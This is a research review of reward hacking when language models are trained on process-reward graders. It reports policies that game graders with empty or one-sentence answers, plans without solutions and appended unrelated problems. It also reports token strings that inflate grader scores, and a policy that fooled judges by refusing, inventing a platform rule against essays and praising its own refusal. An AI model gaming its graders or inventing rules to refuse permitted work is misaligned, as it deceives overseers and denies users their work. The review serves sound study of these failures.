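In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute most reward hacking with process graders to summing the scores. They built a stronger grader by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the human step labels in PRM800K. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly higher than the best comparable open grader at the time. They then trained policies on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, with rewards from the grader, the answer check, or both.

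When the step scores were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, both with the grader alone and with answer rewards added for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

A nine-step solution from training shows how this happens. The first three steps planned the work and the other six solved the problem. The grader gave positive scores to the plan and negative scores to four of the later steps. Summing the scores from each step to the end gave the first step an advantage of +2.54 and the fifth step an advantage of −1.07. The update therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely.

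Cheng and colleagues' method, called PURE, makes a trace worth only as much as its worst step. It replaces each score *rᵢ* with a weighted score:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-r_j/T)} \cdot r_i$$

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score, and the weights for a trace add up to 1. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. With *T* at 0.1, the value in the main experiments, multiplying scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 by their weights gives about 0.002, 0.297 and 0.005. These add up to about 0.30, close to the lowest score.

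The rest of the training algorithm stays the same. The worst step receives credit of about 0.3, as do all the steps before it, because they led to it. Later steps receive almost none. In the nine-step solution, even a milder weighting with *T* at 1 made all nine advantages negative. The largest penalty, −0.32, fell on the first step the grader rejected.

The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks when training used the worst-step rule.

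| Model | Before training | Answers only | Grader only | Grader, with answers for a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The runs with a grader also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the answer-only run on MATH problems, not counting the compute used to run the grader.

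The 53.3% figure is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of its five-point lead over answer-only training comes from one benchmark, the 2023 AMC. The model scored 82.5% on that set of 40 competition problems, compared with 60.0% for answer-only training. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages 0.6 points. The other two models provide better evidence, because their leads on those four benchmarks average more than three points.

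The worst-step rule delayed hacking but did not prevent it. With the grader as the only source of reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was stable for more than 200 training steps, but at step 270 its accuracy fell sharply while the grader's reward rose. Every grader-only run eventually collapsed this way. The 49.3% comes from the best checkpoint, a copy of the model that the researchers saved before the collapse. A developer without known answers would have trouble choosing that checkpoint, because the grader's reward would be the only available measure and it was still rising.

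The form of the hacking depended on the training set-up. With summed scores, the model planned solutions but did not work them out. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps about which identities to apply and never calculated anything.

Another set-up used the average step score of other rollouts as a baseline and subtracted it from the score of each step. This penalised solutions with more steps, so the model wrote its whole solution as one step by avoiding the blank lines that separated steps. Cheng and colleagues removed this bias by calculating the baseline over tokens.

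When the grader was the only source of reward, the model eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This kind of grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect whether a polite phrase is the entire response.

Checking answers against known ones did not prevent every collapse either. In a run that combined both rewards and doubled the grader's scores, Qwen2.5-7B began writing long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving no answer reward to repetitive solutions, but the model began repeating itself in different words, which their repetition measure missed.

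In *PRPO*, Ding and colleagues object that taking the minimum discards the information in the higher scores. If the worst steps in two solutions are equally bad, the rule gives both solutions the same total, even if one is otherwise much better.

A more serious problem is that the stability may not carry over to other graders. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reran PURE's code three times for each combination of model and reward. They built two graders from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, while the other learned without labels, from the probabilities that the original model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" marks when it read several solutions together.

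Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in under 50 training steps with the grader trained on human labels, despite the worst-step rule. With the grader trained without human labels, it completed all 532 steps without signs of hacking and averaged 54.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for answer-only training. Training Qwen2.5-7B failed with both graders. The model was giving empty responses after about 30 steps with the first grader, and responses of a single sensible sentence after about 100 steps with the second.

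Gadetsky and colleagues used a different grader from Cheng and colleagues and doubled the learning rate for grader-only training. Either change could explain the faster collapse. But the rerun shows that a grader's accuracy does not determine how well it resists hacking. The unlabelled grader averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, well below Cheng and colleagues' grader.

Adding answer rewards for a tenth of the problems may also offer less protection than the original result suggests. The policy cannot distinguish the problems that carry an answer reward, so a right answer earns only about 0.1 points on average, while the grader's score counts in full on every problem. If an empty response scores 0.3 points higher than a typical solution's worst step, the answer reward is too small to make up the difference. Gadetsky and colleagues report no accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the labelled grader,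 with or without these answer rewards, because hacking began too quickly.

### Training on the grader's scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) removed the answer reward and used a process reward model's score as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, once with a 1.5-billion-parameter grader from Skywork and once with the Qwen team's released 7-billion-parameter grader.

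The Skywork grader estimates the chance of success given the steps so far, so its score for the last step served as the reward. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, about one of the 30 problems. The policy had learned to write elaborate but incorrect mathematics.

The Qwen grader looks for errors, so the reward was the lowest score it gave any step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

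To find out what the Skywork grader was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had solutions to 2025 AIME problems reworded without changing the mathematics. If the policy had learned better reasoning, the new wording should make little difference.

| Solutions | Average score from the Skywork grader |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

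Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but this does not show that reasoning improved, since accuracy on the training problems hardly changed. It could come from wrong mathematics that the grader happened to score highly. The comparison would also be stronger if it included reworded solutions from the untrained model, because rewording might lower any solution's score a little.

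That effect was small in a separate test on ordinary solutions. Tiwari and colleagues altered thousands of ProcessBench solutions or their questions and measured how the scores changed. They used the Qwen grader and a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the Skywork grader. A good grader should ignore alterations that only reword the text and penalise the others heavily.

| Change | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
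|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording lowered the Skywork grader's scores by 0.02 points on ordinary solutions and by 0.169 points on solutions from the trained policy. The two figures come from Skywork graders of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap. More likely, training pushed the policy towards phrases that the grader overrated and that are uncommon in ordinary solutions. Testing the grader on fixed solutions would not have revealed this weakness.

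Removing the question entirely barely changed the Qwen grader's scores, which is consistent with that grader giving full marks to a sentence that could introduce any solution. The paper says that when questions were swapped, the Skywork grader reliably penalised the mismatch and the Qwen grader mostly missed it. The averages slightly suggest the opposite, so they should be read with caution.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen grader, which lowered its scores by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. Its failure in training was also different, because the opening sentence contained no error to find.

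In a third test, they searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens, mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", raised the small Skywork grader's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on eight solutions. The same string raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions to problems from the following year. The larger Skywork grader was much more resistant, and its scores never rose above 0.39. No string reliably raised the Qwen grader's scores. Yet the Qwen grader was the one that the policy exploited completely within 100 steps, so resistance to this kind of attack is poor evidence that a grader is safe to train on.

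### How the failures compare

| Study | How step scores became the reward | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sum, plus an answer reward | More than a hundred mostly empty steps |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sum | Plans without solutions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Worst step | "Thank you" or nothing |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Worst step | Nothing, or one sentence |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Worst step (Qwen grader) | One opening sentence |
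| Tiwari and colleagues | Last step (Skywork grader) | Elaborate but wrong mathematics |

Graders with different training data and sizes produced similar failures when the step scores were combined by the same rule. Summing the scores rewarded writing steps that easily scored well, and taking the minimum rewarded writing as little as possible. The numerical comparison in the theory section predicts both failures. A better grader of correctness would therefore not fix the near-empty responses, so the reward must also depend on solving the problem.

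The Skywork result is different. That grader was supposed to estimate the chance of success, but it gave high scores to solutions that nearly always failed. Changing the rule for combining scores would probably not have helped, because the scores themselves were wrong.

An answer reward helps only if the grader's scores cannot outweigh it. Gao and colleagues used an answer reward throughout, but the sum of step scores could grow without limit. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes the same problem outside mathematics, in an AI agent that edits videos. With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after the 30th update while the reward for the finished task fell. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought performance back to about the level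 of outcome-only training (0.568 compared with 0.559 on three types of task).

One limit of the experiments with mathematics problems is that the policies had at most 7 billion parameters. A stronger model might earn more of its reward by solving problems correctly, but it might also find the grader's weaknesses faster. In the rerun by Gadetsky and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed in under 50 training steps with the labelled grader, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one lasted several hundred. This single comparison doesn't settle whether larger policies are safer, but it gives no reason to expect that they are.

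Tiwari and colleagues also chose problems that their small model could hardly ever solve, so it had little chance of learning to solve more of them but could easily produce better-sounding text. The result shows how the graders fail on such problems, but not whether they would have helped on moderately difficult ones. PURE's early gains suggest that they might have, at least for a while.

Few developers would train on a grader's scores alone when known answers are available. The result still matters to developers who add a grader to the answer reward, because the grader is effectively the only source of reward on problems where every attempt fails.

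Most of these policies wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions. The experiments did not test graders on the long chains of thought that current reasoning models write. Those are harder to grade, so these results could understate how difficult grading is.

### Graders that reason before they judge

Cheng and colleagues suggested replacing process reward models like these with graders that write an analysis before scoring, partly because such a grader can process the whole response and detect that it contains no solution.

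*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested direct use of the grader's score in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter grader on labels from repeated checks by another language model. Both versions judged every step and then the whole solution, but only one explained its judgement of each step. The researchers used only the verdict on the whole solution as the reward, without known answers.

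| Reward | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known answers | 43.9% |
| Grader without explanations | 44.1% |
| Grader with explanations | 47.4% |

The grader with explanations worked better as a source of reward even though it scored slightly lower on ProcessBench (65.7 compared with 67.5). As in the rerun of PURE, the test on fixed solutions did not predict which grader would work better in training.

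This success depended on strict format rules, which required each solution to contain exactly one final answer and nothing after it. Without those rules, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the grader judged that problem instead. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps and accuracy fell close to zero with both versions of the grader.

The grader's reasoning made its verdict more useful, but using its individual step judgements again gave the policy an incentive to change the number of steps. When the share of correct steps made up 40% of the reward, the policy split simple operations into smaller and smaller steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270. When another formula divided the step rewards by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into one step.

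The most detailed study of training with graders that reason looks at whole answers to open-ended requests, not reasoning steps. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, from 0 to 9, and used these models as judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers.

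Judges that gave a score immediately led to the usual overoptimisation. The policies earned close to 9 from the judge used in training while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. A drift penalty did not prevent it, nor did giving the judge a checklist that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request.

With judges that reasoned before scoring, the scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers would not have predicted this. A 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning produced policies with higher scores than a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, even though it agreed less with gpt-oss-120b (85.9 versus 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement).

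The researchers read the answers of one such policy, built from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to deceive judges. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change, it refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. All 100 answers they inspected used this strategy. gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores after the researchers changed its instructions to target the trick.

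The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared answers in pairs for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the creative writing part of the benchmark, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The reasoning judges produced this result only after they had learned to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone led to ordinary hacking, where the scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer also led to higher scores from gpt-oss-120b than judges that wrote about 40 or 200. One plausible explanation is that the smaller judges had copied the larger model's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that learned to fool a smaller judge could also fool gpt-oss-120b.

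A grader of mathematical reasoning may be harder to fool this way, because a fabricated policy does not change whether a step follows from the one before. But the study shows that a rising score from a second, stronger model does not rule out reward hacking. In mathematics, researchers can check for it without relying on a model's judgement, by measuring accuracy on problems with known answers. Where no such check exists, people have to read what the trained model writes.

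## Training experiments that limit the grader's influence

In the failed runs above, the policy could earn reward by satisfying the grader without solving the problem. Researchers have since given the grader a narrower role, such as choosing which rollouts to train on or finding the first error in a failed attempt. Most of these methods beat answer-only training by a few points in mathematics, and one beats it by more than twenty points on household tasks for AI agents.

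### Using grades to choose rollouts

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) use step scores only to decide which rollouts enter training. Their method, PROF, samples eight rollouts per problem, checks the answers and averages each rollout's step scores. It then keeps four rollouts, balancing right and wrong answers as evenly as the sample allows. It keeps the right answers with the highest averages. For wrong answers, one version keeps those with the lowest averages and another picks at random. PROF puts right answers with only one step, or with 30 or more, at the bottom of the ranking, which discourages two of the hacks described earlier.

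GRPO then trains on the four rollouts using only the answer reward, so the grader cannot create a training signal where the answer check gives none.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The "blend" column adds the average step score to the answer reward.

| Policy | Answers only | Blend | PROF, ranking right answers only | PROF, ranking both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
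| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending did worse than ignoring the grader in all three cases. In the 7-billion-parameter run, the policy's entropy (the randomness of its word choices) quickly fell towards zero, and its answers grew longer and more repetitive.

The blend was a weak baseline, however. Ye and colleagues took it from an earlier paper, along with a weight of 0.8 for the step scores. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the blend's formula as 0.8 times the average step score plus 0.2 for a right answer. Under this formula, a wrong solution with an average score of 0.9 earns 0.72, while a right one with an average of 0.6 earns 0.68. Ye and colleagues' result shows that a grader should not outweigh the answer, but not whether a smaller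 weight would work.

PROF's lead over answer-only training is also uneven across benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, most of the 1.8-point average lead comes from the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages 0.6 points. The smaller Qwen model improved on all five.

In these runs PROF sampled twice as many rollouts as GRPO, so Ye and colleagues also compared the methods at equal compute, counting sampling, training and grading. GRPO trained on all 16 of its rollouts and PROF on 8 of 16. PROF still led by almost two points, with the clearest gains on problems that the starting model never solved. Keeping a random subset of rollouts did only slightly better than GRPO, so the grades contributed to PROF's lead.

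Filtering limits the grader's influence but doesn't remove it, because the filter will more often keep rollouts in any style that the grader overrates. When Ye and colleagues kept four rollouts but increased the number of candidates they sampled, up to 16, accuracy rose and then fell. This resembles the overoptimisation curves for best-of-*n* selection.

The filter also misses many flawed solutions. Claude judged 26% of the starting model's right answers to have flawed reasoning. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas random selection would have removed 50%, so about 18% of the remaining answers were still flawed. After training, a Claude model found flaws in 8% of right answers from GRPO and 6% from PROF. If these figures are comparable, most of the improvement came from the answer reward, although *FAPO* found no such improvement when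 it trained the same model on answers.

*PRO-Step* also uses grades for selection. It pairs better and worse steps from a search tree and trains the policy to prefer the better one. Which step counts as better depends on both the grader's verdict and the quality of the answers each step led to. Across five question-answering benchmarks, the policy gave exactly the right answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% when the pairs were based on answer quality alone.

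### Grading only successful attempts

*Posterior-GRPO* (2025), a method for programming tasks, gives reward for reasoning only if the code passes its tests. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the rule is

$$R = C\,(1 + G)$$

where *C* is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, and *G* is the grade for the reasoning, from 0 to 1. A failed program earns nothing however well its reasoning reads, so the near-empty answers and unfinished plans described earlier would earn nothing either. Among programs that pass, the rule favours sound reasoning over a lucky trick, provided that the grader can tell them apart.

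The gate has less effect once the policy solves most of its training problems. Suppose all eight rollouts pass, four with a grade of 0.90 and four with 0.92. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as in an ungraded group where half the programs pass and half fail. A negligible difference in grade can therefore produce a full-sized update, and this happens more often as the policy improves. Omitting the division or setting a minimum standard deviation would avoid this.

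The gate also provides no help on problems where every attempt fails, which is where step grades could add the most information.

### Finding the first error in failed attempts

In *Save the Good Prefix*, the grader reads only rollouts with wrong answers and looks for the first incorrect step. The policy receives partial credit for the steps before that one. Liu and colleagues chose the task of finding the first error because it has a clear right answer and benchmarks such as ProcessBench measure how well models do it, whereas it is unclear what a score like 0.7 means.

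A token in a right solution is worth 1. In a wrong solution, a token before the first error is worth 0.5 and any later token is worth 0. The method averages these values within each rollout, then subtracts the group's mean from every token's value. In the 16/64 example, assume that all steps have the same length and that the grader finds the slip correctly. The rollouts average 1, 0.33 and 1, for a group mean of 0.78, which gives these advantages:

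| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Slip | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.78 |
| Lucky | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.22 |

The two correct steps shared by the sound and slip traces now receive a net push of −0.06. With the answer reward alone, and without dividing by the standard deviation, they would receive −0.33. For models that already reason well, Liu and colleagues recommend raising negative advantages on the correct steps to zero, which would make the net push positive. The lucky trace keeps its full reward because the method doesn't send it to the grader, so the method doesn't penalize bad reasoning that reaches a right answer.

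Errors in this design have unequal costs. If the grader places the first error too early, some sound steps lose credit, but answer-only training would have penalised them anyway. If it places the error too late, training rewards a mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore used a strict threshold, treating any step that scored below 0.8 as wrong. On 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter grader had these results:

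| Location of the first error | Share of solutions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 63.2% |
| Too early | 25.0% |
| Too late | 7.3% |
| No error found, so no credit given | 4.5% |

So although the grader is exactly right less than two-thirds of the time, it rewards a wrong step in only about 7% of cases. On 300 rollouts from training, it placed the error later than OpenAI's o1 did in 9.3% of cases, so its accuracy held up fairly well on the policy's own text.

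The policy still exploited the credit by splitting its work into more and more steps, so that part of a faulty step fell before the marked error and earned reward. Liu and colleagues then withheld credit from a stretch of text just before the error, as long as the problem statement. This greatly reduced the splitting, though they acknowledge the cut-off is not a principled solution.

They trained three Qwen3 models on about 8,000 MATH problems and tested them on eight benchmarks.

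| Policy | Answers only | Blend | First-error credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Grading made each training step only about 10% longer, so extra compute is unlikely to explain these gains. But about two-thirds of the 8-billion-parameter model's lead comes from one competition, the February 2025 HMMT. Liu and colleagues also tested a method that gives each wrong solution a single reward based on its share of correct steps. It did worse than answer-only training on both base models and about equally well on the third model. This suggests that which steps get credit matters, as well as how much credit the policy receives.

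The case for saving good prefixes is plausible, but one experiment behind it is weaker evidence than it seems. On eight of 30 AIME problems, all 32 full attempts failed, but a continuation from the correct part of a failed attempt succeeded. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 continuations from each correct part, so a problem could receive up to 1,024 continuations, compared with 32 full attempts. Some of those successes may reflect the extra tries.

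### Tying step scores to the outcome

A grader can also score a step by its effect on the final result. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) scores each step by how much it changes the chance that a second model, called the prover, succeeds when it continues from that point. The prover should be neither too strong nor too weak. A step that raises its chance of success from 30% to 60% scores 0.3, but a useful step scores zero if the prover succeeds 98% of the time both before and after it, or if the prover never succeeds.

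Setlur and colleagues trained a grader to predict this change and added its scores to the answer reward. They report that accuracy was more than six points higher than with outcome rewards, and that training was five to six times as sample-efficient. Jia and colleagues' theorem on advantages supports the design, but it does not cover a learned grader that policies can fool. A lucky trick still earns credit if it helps the prover reach the answer.

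*PRIME* (2025) needs no step labels. It trains a language model on whether final answers were right and derives a reward for each token from it:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here π_φ is the trained model, π_ref is a frozen reference model, *y*ₜ is the current token, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the text before it, and β is a scaling constant. PRIME trains π_φ so that the sum of these rewards predicts whether the answer is right. It keeps updating π_φ on the policy's new rollouts, so if the policy starts to write persuasive but wrong solutions, the answer checks can correct the grader. This addresses the problem of a fixed grader scoring unfamiliar text, but it requires known answers throughout training.

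Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose Conditional Reward Modeling, which links steps to the result through the chain rule of probability. The grader estimates *h*(*t*), the chance that step *t* makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. For a trace of *T* steps, the chance of staying on course throughout is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr), \qquad r_t = \log\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)$$

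where *r*ₜ is the reward for step *t*. If three steps have chances of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 of staying on course, *S*(*T*) is about 0.43. The rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.69, so most of the blame falls on the third step. The total, −0.85, is the logarithm of 0.43. As with Clip, no step can earn more than zero, so padding cannot raise the total.

Zhang and colleagues justify the reward by potential-based shaping, but its guarantee does not apply here because it requires the potential to be zero at the end of every trace. Their potential starts at zero and ends at log *S*(*T*). Without an answer check, the policy maximises the grader's estimate of success. A near-empty response could score close to the maximum if the grader does not count a missing answer as a failure.

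They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. The table shows their average results separately for three larger benchmarks (MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench) and for three competitions with 100 problems in total.

| Reward | Uses known answers | Larger benchmarks | Competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional process reward model | No | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| PURE | No | 47.8% | 36.6% |
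| Conditional Reward Modeling | No | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| Answers only | Yes | 50.9% | 36.4% |
| PRIME | Yes | 50.5% | 38.6% |
| PURE | Yes | 54.6% | 38.9% |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | Yes | 55.2% | 44.1% |

Training with the conventional grader led to long, repetitive answers and falling accuracy, while training with Conditional Reward Modeling did not. Both graders learned from the same data and started from the same model, so this is good evidence that the form of the reward matters. Conditional Reward Modeling's rewards are all zero or negative, which may explain much of the difference independently of their link to the outcome.

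The method works surprisingly well without known answers, but the competition figures are noisy. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the policy scored 43.3% without the answer reward and 33.3% with it. Adding an accurate reward is unlikely to have made the method worse, so the drop of three problems is probably due to chance. On the larger benchmarks, the method beat answer-only training by 1.4 points without known answers and by 4.2 points with them.

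### Grading the actions of agents

An AI agent works in turns, taking an action and then receiving a result from its environment. A grader can use that result to check what the action did, so it has more evidence than when it grades a line of mathematics.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, built a grader called DataPRM for agents that analyse data by writing code. They found that existing graders missed code that ran without an error message but gave a wrong result. Those graders also harshly penalised harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name and learning from the error message. DataPRM can run its own code to test a step. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a recoverable mistake and 0 to an unrecoverable one.

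When the graders chose among 16 finished attempts on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter DataPRM picked a right answer 40.9% of the time, compared with 29.1% for the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter mathematics grader. Majority voting reached 38.0%.

For training, Qiu and colleagues combined the average step score with the answer reward, the same general design that failed in mathematics. They weighted the two equally and replaced the grader's score for the last step with the actual result. If results are 0 or 1, a wrong attempt then always earns less than 0.5 and a right one earns more, so the grader's scores can never lift a wrong attempt above a right one. Giving the average step score a weight of 0.8 would remove that guarantee.

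The 7-billion-parameter policy trained with DataPRM scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, beating a policy trained on outcomes alone. With outcome rewards, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps and the reward stopped rising, while with DataPRM entropy stayed around 0.18. The comparison does not equalise compute, and DataPRM used about 21,000 tokens to check a sample, three times as many as a grader that only reads.

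In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a much cheaper grader. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. For each turn, Jev gives the probability that the step made progress towards completing the task. DM-PRM standardises these probabilities within the group of rollouts, weights them, and adds them to the advantage from the outcome.

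The grader receives each action, its result, and whether the whole attempt succeeded, but not the agent's private reasoning. The credit it assigns still applies to every token in the turn, including the reasoning, so a useful action reinforces the reasoning that came before it, even if that reasoning was bad.

Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Two of the methods they compared, GiGPO and GraphGPO, assign credit to individual steps by comparing the outcomes of rollouts that pass through the same situation.

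| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The ALFWorld gain over GRPO is too large to be noise. It appeared in all three training runs, and the 95% interval for the gain in familiar rooms is 17 to 30 points. Extra compute does not explain the gain, because grading took less than 2% of training time and cost under $20 per run. The agents also finished tasks in fewer steps, so training took less time overall than with GRPO.

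Most of that gain does not require a grader, however. GiGPO recovers about 20 of the 24 points in familiar rooms using outcomes alone. Adding DM-PRM brought roughly five to seven points over GiGPO and GraphGPO on ALFWorld, and two to four on WebShop. The WebShop result is also weaker because most of the test goals appeared in training. On goals the policy had never seen, DM-PRM's lead over GRPO falls from 13 points to about 8 (77.0% against 69.2%, in single runs).

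WebShop also shows how reasonable grades can teach the wrong behaviour. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored 0.08 on average and its searches 0.46. When Fan and colleagues compared all actions with one another, the agent learned to search more and buy less, and within three updates its purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 attempts. They solved this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches, and by cutting the grades' weight from 1 to 0.3.

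### Training with worse graders

None of these studies took a good step grader, corrupted a known share of its grades and measured the damage to a policy trained on them, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. The experiment would be simple to run, for example by reversing 10%, 20% and 40% of grades at random, then making the same number of errors favour one phrase or style. The theory predicts that errors favouring one phrase or style would do far more harm than random ones, but the size of the effect in a real training run is unknown.

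The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who replaced the decision model with a crude rule that gave 0 to invalid or repetitive actions and those with no effect, and 1 to all others. After 60 updates on ALFWorld, success was 11.7% with the rule, 32.0% with GRPO alone and 71.1% with the decision model. The rule removed useless actions faster than the decision model did, but it also gave 1 to looking around and checking the inventory, so the agent did those things instead of the task. These are single runs, but they fit the prediction that a grader can score most steps correctly and still do harm through one systematic error.

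Ye and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter grader with a 1.5-billion-parameter one from Skywork, the developer of the small grader that Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to fool.

| Method | 7-billion-parameter grader | 1.5-billion-parameter grader |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| PROF, ranking right answers only | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| PROF, ranking both groups | 51.7% | 50.5% |

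With either grader, PROF scored above the 49.9% of answer-only training, which supports the claim that filtering tolerates a weak grader. Ye and colleagues also say that the weaker grader hurts blending more, but blending's average score did not fall with it. The two graders differ in accuracy, training data and what their scores mean, so the comparison cannot show how much grader error each method tolerates.

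The policies trained with PROF, first-error credit, Conditional Reward Modeling, DataPRM and DM-PRM had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the training runs were fairly short. Fan and colleagues stopped after 150 updates, and Liu and colleagues stopped after five passes through their 8,000 problems. PURE's grader-only run did not collapse until step 270. Limiting the grader's influence should make such a collapse less likely, but these runs are too short to show that it prevents one.

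## What developers of large models have reported

The training experiments in the last two sections used policies with at most 8 billion parameters. Developers' reports describe much larger runs, but they are weaker evidence about causes because developers rarely repeat an expensive run with one part changed and may publish conclusions without the figures behind them. The most detailed reports on this subject come from one company, DeepSeek.

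### DeepSeek-R1's verdict on process reward models

DeepSeek released R1 as a preprint in January 2025 and later published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The underlying model has 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, or about 5.3 million attempts, and used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. Many of the collapses described earlier happened within 300 steps, so a grader in a run of this length would have to withstand far more optimisation.

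DeepSeek used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, either for answers or for steps. In *DeepSeek-R1*, it lists process reward models among its unsuccessful early attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people cannot label enough steps.
- A learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the training process.

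DeepSeek found that graders of reasoning steps were good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but that their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were too limited to justify the extra compute.

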